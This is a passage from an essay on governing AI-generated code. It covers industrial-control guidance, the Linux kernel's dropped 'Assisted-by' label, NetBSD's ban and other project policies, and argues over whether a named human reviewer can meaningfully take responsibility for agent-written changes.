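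Some of the risks it lists are specific to a running model. A model can become less accurate as the plant changes. False alarms can distract staff, and operators who rely on AI can lose the skill to run the equipment by hand.

The guidance divides a site into levels, from sensors and motors at level 0 to office networks at levels 4 and 5. It places language models mostly in the offices and simpler predictive models nearer the machinery. This describes where the models run, but an engineer in the office can still ask a language model for code and load it into a programmable logic controller at level 1.

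### Rules in open-source projects

Open-source projects control what enters many of the libraries and operating systems that suppliers build on. Linux matters most because it runs in many routers, servers and industrial computers. The Linux kernel documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* allows AI-written code in the kernel, but an agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contributor's right to submit the code. A person must review all of the generated code, add that line and take full responsibility for the contribution.

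For most of 2026, Linux kernel contributors also had to add an "Assisted-by" label if AI had helped. Earlier, the developer Sasha Levin had submitted a patch written entirely by a language model without disclosing this, and the patch slowed the kernel down despite review and testing. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews, project leader Linus Torvalds admitted that the patch hadn't been properly reviewed, partly because it wasn't labelled.

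The label didn't work well. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* reports that about 10% of the changes in one development cycle (1,884 of 18,533) carried it, while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. Some people didn't know the rule and others feared a backlash. In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, noted that at least one maintainer was removing the labels before applying patches. In October, the maintainers agreed to drop the requirement, and Levin posted the change.

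Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that a rule makes the project's expectations clear, even if some people cheat. Torvalds replied that he expects contributors to understand their code whatever tools they use. Both have a point, but a label that appears on a tenth of the changes is a poor guide for reviewers, because its absence means almost nothing. The decision also means researchers have lost one of the few standard marks of AI involvement in a major project. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should still describe their tools when they submit a change.

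NetBSD, another operating system, has instead banned AI-generated code since 2024, according to iXBT's *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). Its guidelines presume that such code is "tainted", meaning its copyright status is doubtful, and allow exceptions only with written approval from the project's core team. The rule is therefore mainly about licensing. Like a labelling rule, a ban depends on contributors being honest, because reviewers can't reliably recognise AI-written code by reading it.

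Other projects fall in between. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) reports that Mesa, which makes graphics software, requires contributors to understand any AI-generated code they submit. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, debated AI-generated contributions in early 2026 but made no decision, according to Brockmeier's *Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions* (2026).

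### A named person for every change

The kernel's policy is based on the idea that a named person should answer for each change. People check more carefully when they expect to be held responsible for the result, and when a change breaks something, the team needs somebody who can explain it. A model also can't certify where code came from or pay damages.

The objection to requiring an engineer's signature is that the engineer may not have time to read everything they sign for. Suppose an engineer has ten hours a week for review and can carefully read 200 lines an hour, or 2,000 lines a week. If agents produce 10,000 lines a week and the engineer signs for all of them, 80% of the code hasn't been properly read. Even if careful reading finds 70% of faults (a generous figure, given how much the reviewers in the trials missed), the engineer finds only 14% of the total (0.2 × 0.7). When one of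 the missed faults causes an accident, the engineer will be on record as having approved the code. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Requiring more signatures doesn't remove the problem. Amazon requires two people to review each change to its critical systems, but this helps only if both have the time to review the change and the authority to refuse it. The FAA technician in Arkansas lacked that authority.

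The objection is decisive against signatures that people give without reading, but a named person can still be responsible if they have the power to slow the work down. Kernel maintainers can reject a submission without detailed review if its author can't explain it, and they can ask for extra testing or give AI-generated work a lower priority. They are volunteers or employees of many different companies, so no single manager can order them to accept a submission. An engineer whose employer sets targets for merged code has much less power to delay or reject it.

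For commercial products, it makes more sense to hold the company responsible, as the EU's product laws do, because the company decides how much code its agents produce and how many reviewers it employs. The company can still name an engineer for each change, so that someone knows the code well. An assessor could then check whether this works in practice by asking how many lines each reviewer approves per hour and how often reviewers have rejected a change without being overruled.
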